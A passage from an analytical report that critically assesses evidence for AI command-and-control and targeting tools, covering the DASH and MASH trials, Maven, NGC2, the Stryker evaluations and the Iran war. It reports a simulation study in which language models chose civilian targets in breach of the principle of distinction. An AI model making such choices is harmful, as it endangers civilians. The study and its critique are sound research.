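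A shared picture need not be identical for every user, and defence planners have never quite settled on the word "common" in "common operational picture". Llinas and colleagues list "consistent", "relevant" and "user defined" as alternatives. "Consistent" is probably the most realistic aim, because the brigade, battalion and company can then see different amounts of detail, as long as they know about any contradictions between their pictures.

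The hardest problem is that users can't tell why something is missing from their map. If a company commander's map shows nothing on the far bank, there may be nothing there, or the report may not have reached him yet, the software may have ranked it too low, or he may not be cleared to see it. Showing the time of the last update would help with delays, and a count of hidden reports would help with ranking. Withheld information is harder to flag, because marking it on the map would reveal to him, or to anyone who captures his tablet, that something is there.

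## Controlled trials of speed and accuracy

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools against its own battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match them to targets, in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, programmers have about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas to build a tool, with military operators beside them to try it out. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the first three experiments covered one part of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The tools propose actions, mostly starting from a target or problem that the scenario supplies, so the experiments leave out much of the work of fusing and ranking reports.

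### DASH-1: the same people with and without tools

The first experiment, in April 2025, tested tools for working out what could be done about an object on the battlefield. For example, an enemy aircraft might be a target, while a friendly ship might need rescue or fuel. The official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the task as finding the actions that are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them.

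The battle managers first worked through a simulated battle without the new tools, and later through a similar one with them. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had without it and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

The trial tested the same people with and without the tools, which is a sensible way to measure a decision aid, but everyone did the run without tools first. By the second run they had more practice with the simulator and had been helping the programmers, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. If half the crews had started with the tools, the assessors could have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of practice. Practice alone probably doesn't make people seven times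 faster, but Henley doesn't give the number of participants or the results for individual tools, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the software.

### DASH-2: how eight seconds became "400 times faster"

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that a task may call for one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the programmers first watched crews work without machine help. Final demonstrations then compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

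Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, gave reporters the figures that made the headlines. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these into a ratio by working out the average time per option:

People: 960 seconds / 3 options = 320 seconds per option

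Software: 8 seconds / 10 options = 0.8 seconds per option

Ratio: 320 / 0.8 = 400

This ratio counts every extra option in the software's favour, even if a commander has no use for ten. Measured by the time taken to produce a set of options, the software was 120 times faster (960 / 8). Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, gave a much lower figure in a statement to DefenseScoop, saying that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". He didn't explain which times he was comparing.

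The figures for quantity don't fit together well either. Claude's ten options against three is roughly a three-fold increase, but Ohlund reported a thirty-fold one. He also said two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours to read one hour's output. The tools also ranked their solutions, so in practice the officer would read the first few, and the quality of the ranking would matter far more than the total.

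The Air Force reported that the software made about as many errors as people did. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 bad ones, and some would be hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. An officer would have to know both the weapon and the weather to catch that. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, and he is probably right that programmers with more time would include the weather.

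Besides speed, some participants saw a benefit in being shown options they might not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A tool with data on every service's equipment could suggest the satellite. The published results don't show how often participants were given unfamiliar options or whether those options were better.

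### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In the third experiment, in September 2025, participants had to produce fuller plans. For example, a bomber might approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, intelligence or cyber support. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools.

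According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard. Ohlund described the software as up to 90 per cent faster. A 90 per cent cut would reduce 19 minutes only to about two, so the speed figures probably come from different comparisons.

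The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 per cent describes human performance in general. Henley gives no score for the average tool or for the best human crew. Singling out the best tool after the test exaggerates its ability, because a top score is usually partly luck. If seven tools each produced workable options 85 per cent of the time, and assessors graded 30 options from each, any particular tool would have about a 5 per cent chance of scoring 97 per cent or higher (at least 29 out of 30). The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 29 per cent.

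Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though. The Air Force release doesn't give the number of options behind either percentage, but if each is a simple share of the options, there must have been at least 29 from the software to round to 97 per cent and at least 21 from people to round to 48 per cent. Even with those minimums (28 of 29 and 10 of 21), the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 83 to 99 per cent for the software and 28 to 68 per cent for people, so they wouldn't overlap. This assumes that each option is a separate test, which wouldn't be true if, for example, a tool produced twenty plans that all relied on the same refuelling route, because one mistake about the route would ruin them all.

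A bigger doubt is whether the contest was fair. Ohlund listed many reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems that went beyond air operations, allowed an hour to solve them, and kept the operators under stress. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare.

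People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Operators often forgot or misremembered parts of it. But the company with the best tool had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, so the 97 per cent reflects the programmers' preparation as well as the tool. The 48 per cent comes from people who were working outside their speciality.

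People at war also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, which is a good argument for having such a tool, and an officer with no knowledge of jammers may gain the most from one. But programmers may have no chance to tidy the data in a war, and the enemy will be trying to corrupt it. Experienced staff from several services might also do much better than 48 per cent, but the published results include no such group.

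Henley also doesn't identify who decided which options were viable, and Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them. Judging a plan involves opinion, and assessors may mark plans differently if they can tell which came from a machine and which from a hurried crew. The usual precaution is to have at least two people grade each plan without knowing its source, and to publish how often they agree. The releases don't show whether the Air Force did this.

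Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the tools worked from a fixed set of checked documents, which makes invented facts less likely. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH-2 involved weather, but DASH-3 included weather only through effects that people added by hand, such as closed airfields.

These public figures come from Air Force releases and officials' remarks to reporters. The Air Force may already hold data that would answer some of the questions, because one of its research units, the 711th Human Performance Wing, took part in all three experiments. In DASH-2 the wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

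### From a list of options to an order

The headline times for DASH-2 and DASH-3, like the "within seconds" promised for Agent Network, exclude the time needed to check the options, choose one and turn it into an order. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, according to Breaking Defense, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The total time should also include the time people spend completing these partial solutions.

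Suppose the battalion at the river had a tool as fast as the ones in DASH-2. Apart from the 16 minutes and the eight seconds, the times in this example are invented. Working by hand, the staff need 16 minutes to plan three ways across. They know these plans, so they can check each one in a minute. The commander takes three minutes to choose, and writing and sending the order takes another three. The software produces ten options in eight seconds, but the staff have never seen them and need two minutes per option to look up the bridge's load limit, the age of the enemy sightings and the vehicles' fuel state.

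| Step | By hand, three options | Software, all ten checked | Software, top three checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the options | 16 min | 8 s | 8 s |
| Check them | 3 min | 20 min | 6 min |
| Choose one | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Write and send the order | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 25 min | about 26 min | about 12 min |

If the staff check all ten options, they lose the whole saving. If they check only the top three, the process is about twice as fast, not 120 or 400 times. The thirteen minutes saved could still matter a great deal at a river. A faster generator could save at most another eight seconds. Speeding up one stage can't save more time than that stage used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

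Checking only three options also means relying on the software's ranking. Options from the same program often share a fault, so all three may fail together more often than if their chances were independent. With independent 70 per cent chances of working, all three would fail less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the software has missed the report of cracks in the pier, it may rank three bridge crossings at the top and the ford eighth. Staff in a hurry might also skip the check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Skipping the check would save more time, but the battalion would drive onto a damaged bridge.

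Software could do some of the checking. A simple program could compare each weapon's sensor with the weather forecast and reject Claude's infrared example in a fraction of a second. It would need a reliable forecast and a rule written in advance, so people would still have to look for mistakes that nobody had foreseen.

DASH-1's seven-fold improvement is therefore more useful than the larger ratios from the later experiments, despite its problem with practice, because it measures how quickly people reached decisions with the tools. This is much closer to what a commander would notice.

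### Later rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, which joined the functions from the first three DASH rounds. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Each simulation combined tools from different teams. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and nobody catches mistakes between stages, the final plan is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

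Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now complete five or six with the tool. This is one team's account, and the team had also gained a week's experience. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis of the data was "ongoing", and he gave no accuracy figures. The operators served as "expert evaluators" and gave the programmers constant feedback, which helps improve the software but means they weren't independent judges of it.

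Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* mentions runs with and without the companies' tools. The project's lead scientist said a well-designed team of people and machines could free up an operator's mental resources. The release, published in September, contains no figures for speed, accuracy or workload.

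### A language model without a network

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested language models that a cut-off unit could run on a laptop. Their system searches a Brazilian Air Force manual for identifying radars and other electronic equipment, then gives the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. The system accepts images as well as text and needs no internet connection.

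Four trained image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual in front of them. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system, using the freely available model Qwen 2.5, scored 8 in 7.1 minutes. This equals the lowest of the four analysts' scores, although Dantas and colleagues write in their abstract that the system matches the human score.

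The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it also had to write two to four lines of justification, which an officer would need to check the answer. The lowest-scoring analyst reached the same score, 8 out of 10, in 15 minutes. Much of the system's delay came from the laptop, whose graphics card had too little memory for the model, so better hardware would reduce it.

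A smaller model, Llama 3.1, fitted in that memory and scored 7 in half a minute. Its score fell to 5 when it had to justify its answers. The researchers suggest that an early mistake in an explanation can lead to a wrong final answer. That is plausible, but a difference of two questions could also be due to chance, and they used a more random setting for the runs with justifications.

No analyst used the system in this pilot, so the study compares people alone with software alone, as the headline figures for DASH-3 do. The four analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, which provides a baseline for a later trial with AI assistance.

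### Plans that work but break the law

A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful. For example, shelling a riverbank might be sound in range, timing and ammunition but put families in a nearby school at unacceptable risk. The Air Force's account of DASH-3 doesn't define "tactically valid", so it is unclear whether the assessors considered civilians.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose actions in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns and set in one of three regions. It measured how often each model chose civilian targets, how often it chose targets with both civilian and military uses, and what level of civilian casualties it would tolerate.

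All three models chose civilian targets, which violates the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian from military objects. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that asked each model a single question would have missed the increase.

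These are older models without military adaptation, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a specially adapted system would behave. He also compares the models only with one another, so the study doesn't show how often officers would make the same choices under the same pressure. Still, the number of civilian strikes varied nearly four-fold between models. This matters for the Air Force's plan, demonstrated in MASH, to swap one company's tool for another's as better ones appear. A replacement could be faster and more accurate about fuel and routes but also more likely to hit a school, so the Air Force would need to repeat the legal tests after every swap.

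### Testing the picture itself

The DASH and MASH trials test planning aids, the Brazilian pilot tests answers about a manual, and Drinkall's simulations test a model's own choices. These studies give only indirect evidence on whether an AI-ranked picture helps a commander understand a battle or make better decisions. A tool that plans well from a clean briefing could plan just as quickly from a picture that omits a school.

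A direct trial could give two groups of commanders the same 400 reports, including the one about the families at the school. One group would see the reports ranked by the software, and the other would see them ranked by experienced staff. Researchers would periodically pause the exercise, blank the screens and ask each commander where the enemy, her own units and the civilians were. Assessors who didn't know which ranking she had used would then grade her orders. In some runs, the researchers would deliberately rank the school report too low to appear on the software's first page, to test whether commanders look beyond it.

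## Exercises and wartime use

In a war or a large exercise, researchers can watch a working system for weeks or months. They may see tired soldiers skip a data-entry form, radios fail in a valley, or staff stop trusting an alert that has been wrong too often. A two-week test in Las Vegas is unlikely to reveal any of these problems. Observers in the field can also check whether a report that reached headquarters ever got to the infantry. However, they can't blank a commander's screen and question her during a war, as they could in a laboratory.

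Working out what caused a result is much harder. A unit that receives new software often receives new vehicles and extra training at the same time, and no second unit fights the same battle without them. Armed forces also classify most of the data, so the public account often comes from people who bought, built or used the system. For example, Tunnell, an American colonel, wrote a favourable case study of a networked brigade he had commanded in Afghanistan. He knew the operation better than an outsider could have, but he was evaluating his own performance.

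### A helicopter rescue and a minefield

The US Army's Stryker brigades, formations of several thousand soldiers in eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, went to Iraq with a full set of the Army's digital command systems, including the vehicle tracker FBCB2. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, compared a Stryker unit's mission to recover a downed helicopter in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, with a 1993 rescue in Mogadishu. The American troops in Mogadishu had no digital command network, and they took all night to rescue soldiers trapped around a crashed helicopter.

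At Tal Afar the unit recovered the wreckage, drove off the attackers and returned to its base in less than three hours, according to Government Executive's *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications* (2007). RAND's analysts concluded that digital networking and satellite voice links had contributed directly to this result. With these links, commanders could decide faster, coordinate several moving units and talk to aircraft overhead.

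RAND's analysts also pointed out other differences between the two battles. The Strykers had armour, whereas most of the vehicles in Mogadishu were unarmoured trucks, and the enemy force at Tal Afar was smaller. The analysts noted that the slow response in Mogadishu gave more fighters time to gather, so the smaller force at Tal Afar may have been partly due to the speed that the network made possible. Two battles are too few to separate these effects.

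*Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) made a better comparison, between three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications, while the two Stryker brigades had the full set. The authors asked whether the network gave a unit better information and, separately, whether better information made the unit more effective. Comparing units in one area removes differences in terrain and local population. However, the units served one after another while the insurgency was changing, and later units could learn from earlier ones.

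The most revealing evidence on the Stryker brigades comes from outside observers of an exercise. Congress had required the Army to evaluate the first brigade before it went to war. In April and May 2003, the brigade fought mock battles at training centres in California and Louisiana, while evaluators trained in its methods recorded what it did. Staff from GAO, the congressional audit office, watched some of the missions and analysed the evaluators' comments for *Military Transformation* (2003).

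GAO found "inconsistent and incomplete maintenance of a common operating picture". The reconnaissance squadron sent more information than the brigade's staff could process. Soldiers often failed to enter enemy positions into the system. Only half the Strykers in each infantry platoon had FBCB2, and infantry on foot had no digital link to it. Companies that weren't sure where their own soldiers were could make less use of their mortars.

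Soldiers also found the system's standard message forms cumbersome and typed ordinary text instead. Other command systems couldn't read that text automatically, so somebody had to copy the information across, and the wider picture became inaccurate when nobody did. Artillery requests slowed down because the soldiers who received them as plain text had to retype them.

In several cases individual Strykers, and once an entire unit, drove through a minefield that somebody had already entered into the system. They lost time or took casualties under the exercise's rules. The drivers had access to the map but didn't use it. The software would have passed a test of its accuracy, because the minefield was mapped correctly.

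GAO blamed most of these problems on inadequate training. The brigade had never trained as a whole before it reached California, and only three of its six battalions had been through an outside evaluation. One unit worked out its own way to keep the positions of infantry on foot up to date, which supports GAO's explanation. But half of the vehicles lacked FBCB2, which training could not have fixed. The Pentagon certified the brigade as effective in September 2003, and the brigade then trained further and deployed to Iraq.

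The evaluators' comments were subjective, and no brigade without the network went through the same battles. The comments are still relevant to RAND's comparison. GAO reports that the vehicle alone let units finish some tasks in minutes that had taken other infantry hours. A fast armoured vehicle and a good map would both shorten a helicopter rescue.

John Garstka, a supporter of networked warfare, has described the same gap between the friendly and enemy pictures. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, quotes him as saying that the network improved the ability to share information tenfold to a hundredfold in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He admits that enemy positions were much less clear than friendly ones because the two pictures were on different networks. His figures are for information sharing, which is easier to improve than a commander's knowledge of where the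 enemy is.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known productivity claim for Maven comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that deploys at short notice. From about 2020, the corps developed its version of the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to units, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

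*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That cell dealt with time-critical targets, which may move or disappear if not struck soon, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history.

Probasco and her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. They wanted to learn how the corps had built the software. She writes that details of its use were neither her focus nor suitable for publication, so she doesn't define "performance". It could mean the number of targets processed in a day, the time each one took, or the share correctly identified. A small cell might process as many targets in a day as a large one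 but identify fewer of them correctly.

The headcounts may not cover the same work either. At least 21 software companies helped develop the system, and a contractor managed them. If the 2,000 people of 2003 included analysts and technicians who supported the cell, a fair count for the corps would include its outside support too. If that support came to 180 people, an invented number, the advantage would fall from a hundred-fold to ten-fold, which would still be a large saving. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy who was trying to hide, whereas in an exercise the organisers place the targets and know where they are.

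Maven plausibly reduced the number of staff the corps needed. Before Maven, the corps's artillery staff had no easy access to satellite images, and people passed each request by hand from the analyst to the commander and then to the firing unit. Software that copies and forwards these requests can replace many clerks, even if it cannot identify tanks correctly.

During repeated exercises, soldiers also noticed that an image-recognition algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, a fault that a short trial could easily have missed. They worked with its developers to improve it. The corps and the developers worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise, so they could make corrections quickly. A unit in combat may have no engineers beside it and no known set of targets to check the algorithm against.

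Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). Any check by a second person would have to come out of the same 72 seconds. That much time might be enough to dismiss a burnt-out truck, but probably not to find out whether families have moved into a building since the last photograph.

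### The Army's new command system

The US Army has tested NGC2, its new command and control system, much faster than it tested the Stryker brigade. *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes a first demonstration at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025. In July the Army chose a team led by Anduril to build a prototype.

Seven weeks later, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, warned of "fundamental security" problems in an internal Army memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025). The Army also couldn't verify that the software itself was secure. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy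 was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

An intruder who could read the shared map would know where every friendly vehicle was. One who could also change it might move the symbol for a minefield. If the Army couldn't see what users were doing, it would have trouble finding out who had moved the symbol or which other entries to distrust.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the weaknesses were in an earlier version and that the Army had worked with the developer to sort and reduce them (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

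These replies are plausible. A prototype only weeks old is bound to have flaws, and an internal reviewer is supposed to find them. However, Palantir's reply covered only its own platform, while Chiulli's warning also covered other companies' applications running on the system. NGC2 depends on many suppliers adding applications, and each new one could reintroduce the problem. A published retest by a team from outside the programme would be much stronger evidence than a statement that the problem has been fixed.

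The trials grew quickly after that. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado worked with Anduril's team, and the 25th in Hawaii worked with a team led by Lockheed Martin. In May 2026 the 4th ran an exercise called Ivy Mass across two training areas and faced cyberattacks and jamming modelled on real threats. That month the 25th linked sensors, artillery and airspace management from Hawaii, the American mainland and the Philippines in its Lightning Surge 3 exercise. According to the U.S. Army account, Ivy Mass "stressed every element" of the system at the scale of a division. The account gives no figures for how often the picture was late, incomplete or wrong.

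The Army described a July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, in which a whole division would use NGC2 against an opposing force, as the "culminating event" of this series. Such an exercise tests a shared picture far better than a scripted demonstration because the opponent can hide, move and jam. Afterwards, the Army declared the system ready to scale. Lawrence reported overheating hardware and unconnected drones in the field, but neither those reports nor the Army's declaration measures what commanders knew during the battle.

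Useful measures from such an exercise would be fairly simple. The organisers at Fort Irwin track both sides, so they could compare each headquarters' map with the true positions at regular intervals. They could also count the enemy units missing from the map, time how long a scout's sighting took to reach a company across the battlefield, and count cases like the Stryker minefield, where the right information was available but nobody used it.

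NGC2 also differed from the Stryker programme in the order of events. Congress barred the Army from buying vehicles for any Stryker brigade beyond the third until 30 days after the Pentagon had reported on the evaluation and certified the design. For NGC2, the Army chose Anduril's data layer in June 2026, a month before the culminating exercise. It did so under a ten-year contract, worth up to $20 billion, that it had awarded Anduril in March, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

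There is a reasonable case for working in this order. The Army had ten months of feedback from two divisions by June, and software is much cheaper to correct after fielding than armoured vehicles are. But other companies write their applications for the data layer, so it is the hardest part to replace if it works poorly in the exercise. The better cost and schedule information that GAO requested in August 2026 would help Congress to follow the spending, but not to judge whether soldiers had a better operating picture.

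### Maven in the Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest wartime test so far. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what Maven did, drawing mostly on a talk that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave at a Palantir conference in March. Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications in one operating picture. It then identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

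Stanley's account is better evidence than a seller's demonstration that Maven proposes action, because he was describing a war in progress, though he was speaking at the seller's event. Commanders could also use Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the combined system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare writes that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Even if Claude ranked targets well, that wouldn't show that the replacement models do.

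Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and the War Data Platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks. He said that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours".

The two figures can't describe the same interval. Synchronising means coordinating what different headquarters and services will strike, when and with what, so that two aircraft don't attack the same bunker while another target is left alone. If that still takes hours, the full process from finding a target to striking it can't usually take seconds, unless the coordination happened in advance. The seconds probably cover one stage, such as matching a known target to an available weapon. Stanley didn't define when either measurement began or ended.

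The two improvements also differ greatly in size. Stanley gave only the units, but to take invented figures, a fall from three days to thirty seconds would be 8,640-fold, while a fall from two weeks to six hours would be 56-fold. The smaller improvement may well matter more to a commander, because coordination is the slower stage and even six hours give a mobile missile launcher plenty of time to drive away.

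According to Terrill, defence officials said they found and bombed more than 2,000 separate targets with Maven's help in the first 96 hours of the war. That is about 21 an hour, or one every 2.9 minutes. This average would limit review time to less than three minutes per target only if a single team had reviewed all the targets, one at a time, after the war began.

| Teams reviewing in parallel | Time available for each target |
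|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 4.8 hours |

Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets months earlier. Air defence sites and headquarters don't move much, and military planners keep lists of them in peacetime. The pace later in the war fits this explanation. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. If 2,000 of them came in the first four days, the rate for the remaining 34 was about 13.5 an hour, roughly a third lower than at the start. A shortage of weapons or aircraft could also explain the drop.

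So a rate of 21 an hour is compatible with hours of careful checking and with almost none. To find out which it was, an investigator would need to know when each target entered the list, when a person approved it and what that person opened in between. The age of the evidence would also matter, because a careful review in January could be worthless by March if people had moved into the building.

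The rate does not measure accuracy either. At an illustrative accuracy of 98 per cent, 260 of the records behind 13,000 strikes would be wrong. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military target. News organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings, including a school at Minab. The number of targets also depends on how a target is defined, since an air base with twenty buildings could count as one target or twenty.

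It is also unclear how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on Maven. The number of aircraft, missiles and refuelling tankers limits how many targets a force can strike in a day, whatever software it uses. Stanley compared the campaign with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts sifted drone footage by hand, but those were long counterinsurgency wars with far fewer fixed military targets. A fairer comparison would estimate what the same force could have done against Iran with its older systems.

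Stanley also reported that the number of users grew four-fold and daily consumption of AI data eight-fold. The platform had more than 50,000 users, and he described hundreds of them sharing the same resources at one time. Maven had become a normal working tool by then, and the journalist Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press that every American combatant command uses it. Heavy use in a war suggests that officers found it convenient, or that their headquarters had put the information they needed only in Maven.

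Stanley told the Palantir conference that officers used to consult "eight or nine systems" and that Maven put everything into one display. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) later gives the number as "six, eight, ten". Whatever the exact number, a single display spares officers from copying coordinates between screens. But separate systems sometimes disagree, which tells an officer that one of them is wrong. If a single display resolves the conflict itself, she may never know about it.

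Officials also say that the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so staff cannot check the software's work by repeating it. They can read samples and look for missed reports after something goes wrong, but people never read most of the pages.

Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works, but how to extend it to more than three million users. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, acknowledges that military leaders credit Maven with much faster strikes, but says many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested. The war is good evidence that Maven can run under a heavy load and that thousands of people will use it, but weak evidence of how often its operating picture was accurate. The published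 figures cover strikes and users, and nobody has published a count of errors.

### Deployed units and the Marine Corps

Most of the wartime figures describe headquarters with good connections. For units further forward, Stanley reported that his office had sped up the delivery of four more Maven-linked nodes, due in Central Command's region "in the coming days and weeks". The nodes are meant to give deployed units access to the wider system and feed local data into it. Figures on how long units had worked without a connection, and how far their maps had drifted from the headquarters' map by the time they reconnected, would be more useful than a count of nodes.

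The Marine Corps has gone furthest in making Maven part of everyday work. Some 5,500 Marines, out of an active force of about 170,000, used it in the month before an August training summit, according to Terrill. The Corps has since opened it to every command.

Terrill (2026) writes in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that from 7 July all Marine units had to report their operations through ODIN (Operational Data Integration Nexus), an application inside Maven. Units used to write situation reports as documents, which each headquarters collected, combined and passed on. With ODIN, Marines fill in structured fields, and the software gathers the entries into a continuously updated dashboard.

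A shared operating picture could prevent the double counting that occurs when several headquarters rewrite the same message, because everyone can see the same entry with its original author and time. It also saves the hours staff spend rewriting messages.

The Stryker evaluation gives a reason for caution, because the soldiers in that exercise also had structured message forms and avoided them as cumbersome. Marines who are ordered to complete a form may still fill it in carelessly. A form may also leave no way to record doubt. If a menu offered only "open", "damaged" and "closed", the scouts couldn't use it to warn that the bridge "might not take the tanks".

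Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, a senior planner at Marine headquarters, said that ODIN would give Marines the "near real-time information" they need to fight while spread over large distances. The Corps could test this claim by comparing when each event happened with when it appeared on the dashboard, and by checking a sample of entries against what the unit's officers remember. ODIN also covers routine activities and investments, so a good result in peacetime garrisons wouldn't necessarily hold for a company under fire.

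Training may largely determine how well units use these systems. GAO traced most of the Stryker brigade's problems to people who didn't know their systems well enough, and the services seem to have taken a similar view of Maven. The Army has directed its Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, to add the software to its core curriculum, and the Marine Corps is asking commands to appoint someone to lead its introduction. Officers who learn with Maven from the start should make fewer mistakes operating it, but they will have had less practice maintaining an operating picture without it, which they would need to do if the network failed.

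### Ukraine and the allies

Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, has been tested for longer and in harder conditions than any of the American ones. It puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared digital map, which units can open on ordinary computers and tablets. They have used it for years against an army that jams their radios, attacks their networks and hides its vehicles. Delta would probably have fallen out of use if it were too slow or fragile for these conditions.

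Staying in use is an easy test to pass, though, and it doesn't show how much Delta contributes. Ukraine's drones, artillery and tactics changed at the same time as its software, so a brigade that destroyed more vehicles after joining Delta may just have had more drones. Ukrainian units did not all adopt the system at once, so those that joined later could serve as the comparison group that most wartime evidence lacks. Researchers could track the time from sighting to strike in both early and late adopters, but they would have to allow for the chance that the best-led brigades joined first.

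American software has a different role in Ukraine, where it helps officials manage aid. European Command and Stanley's office built Project Koravai, a registry that coordinates weapons deliveries, training and other aid. They also built Sky Blue Environment, in which the United States, NATO and the European Union plan their support. Stanley presents both as AI-enabled tools used in real wartime conditions. They help officials track what Ukraine has been promised and what has arrived, which is valuable but much easier than tracking enemy forces that are trying to avoid detection.

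For allies fighting beside American troops, the main problem is deciding what each country may see. Probasco reports that Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and clearance, and that this helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. She doesn't say how long it took to release information to them or how much of the American picture they received. An allied battalion could have completed the exercise unaware that the Americans had a warning about its sector that they had not shared.

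## Inquiries into failures

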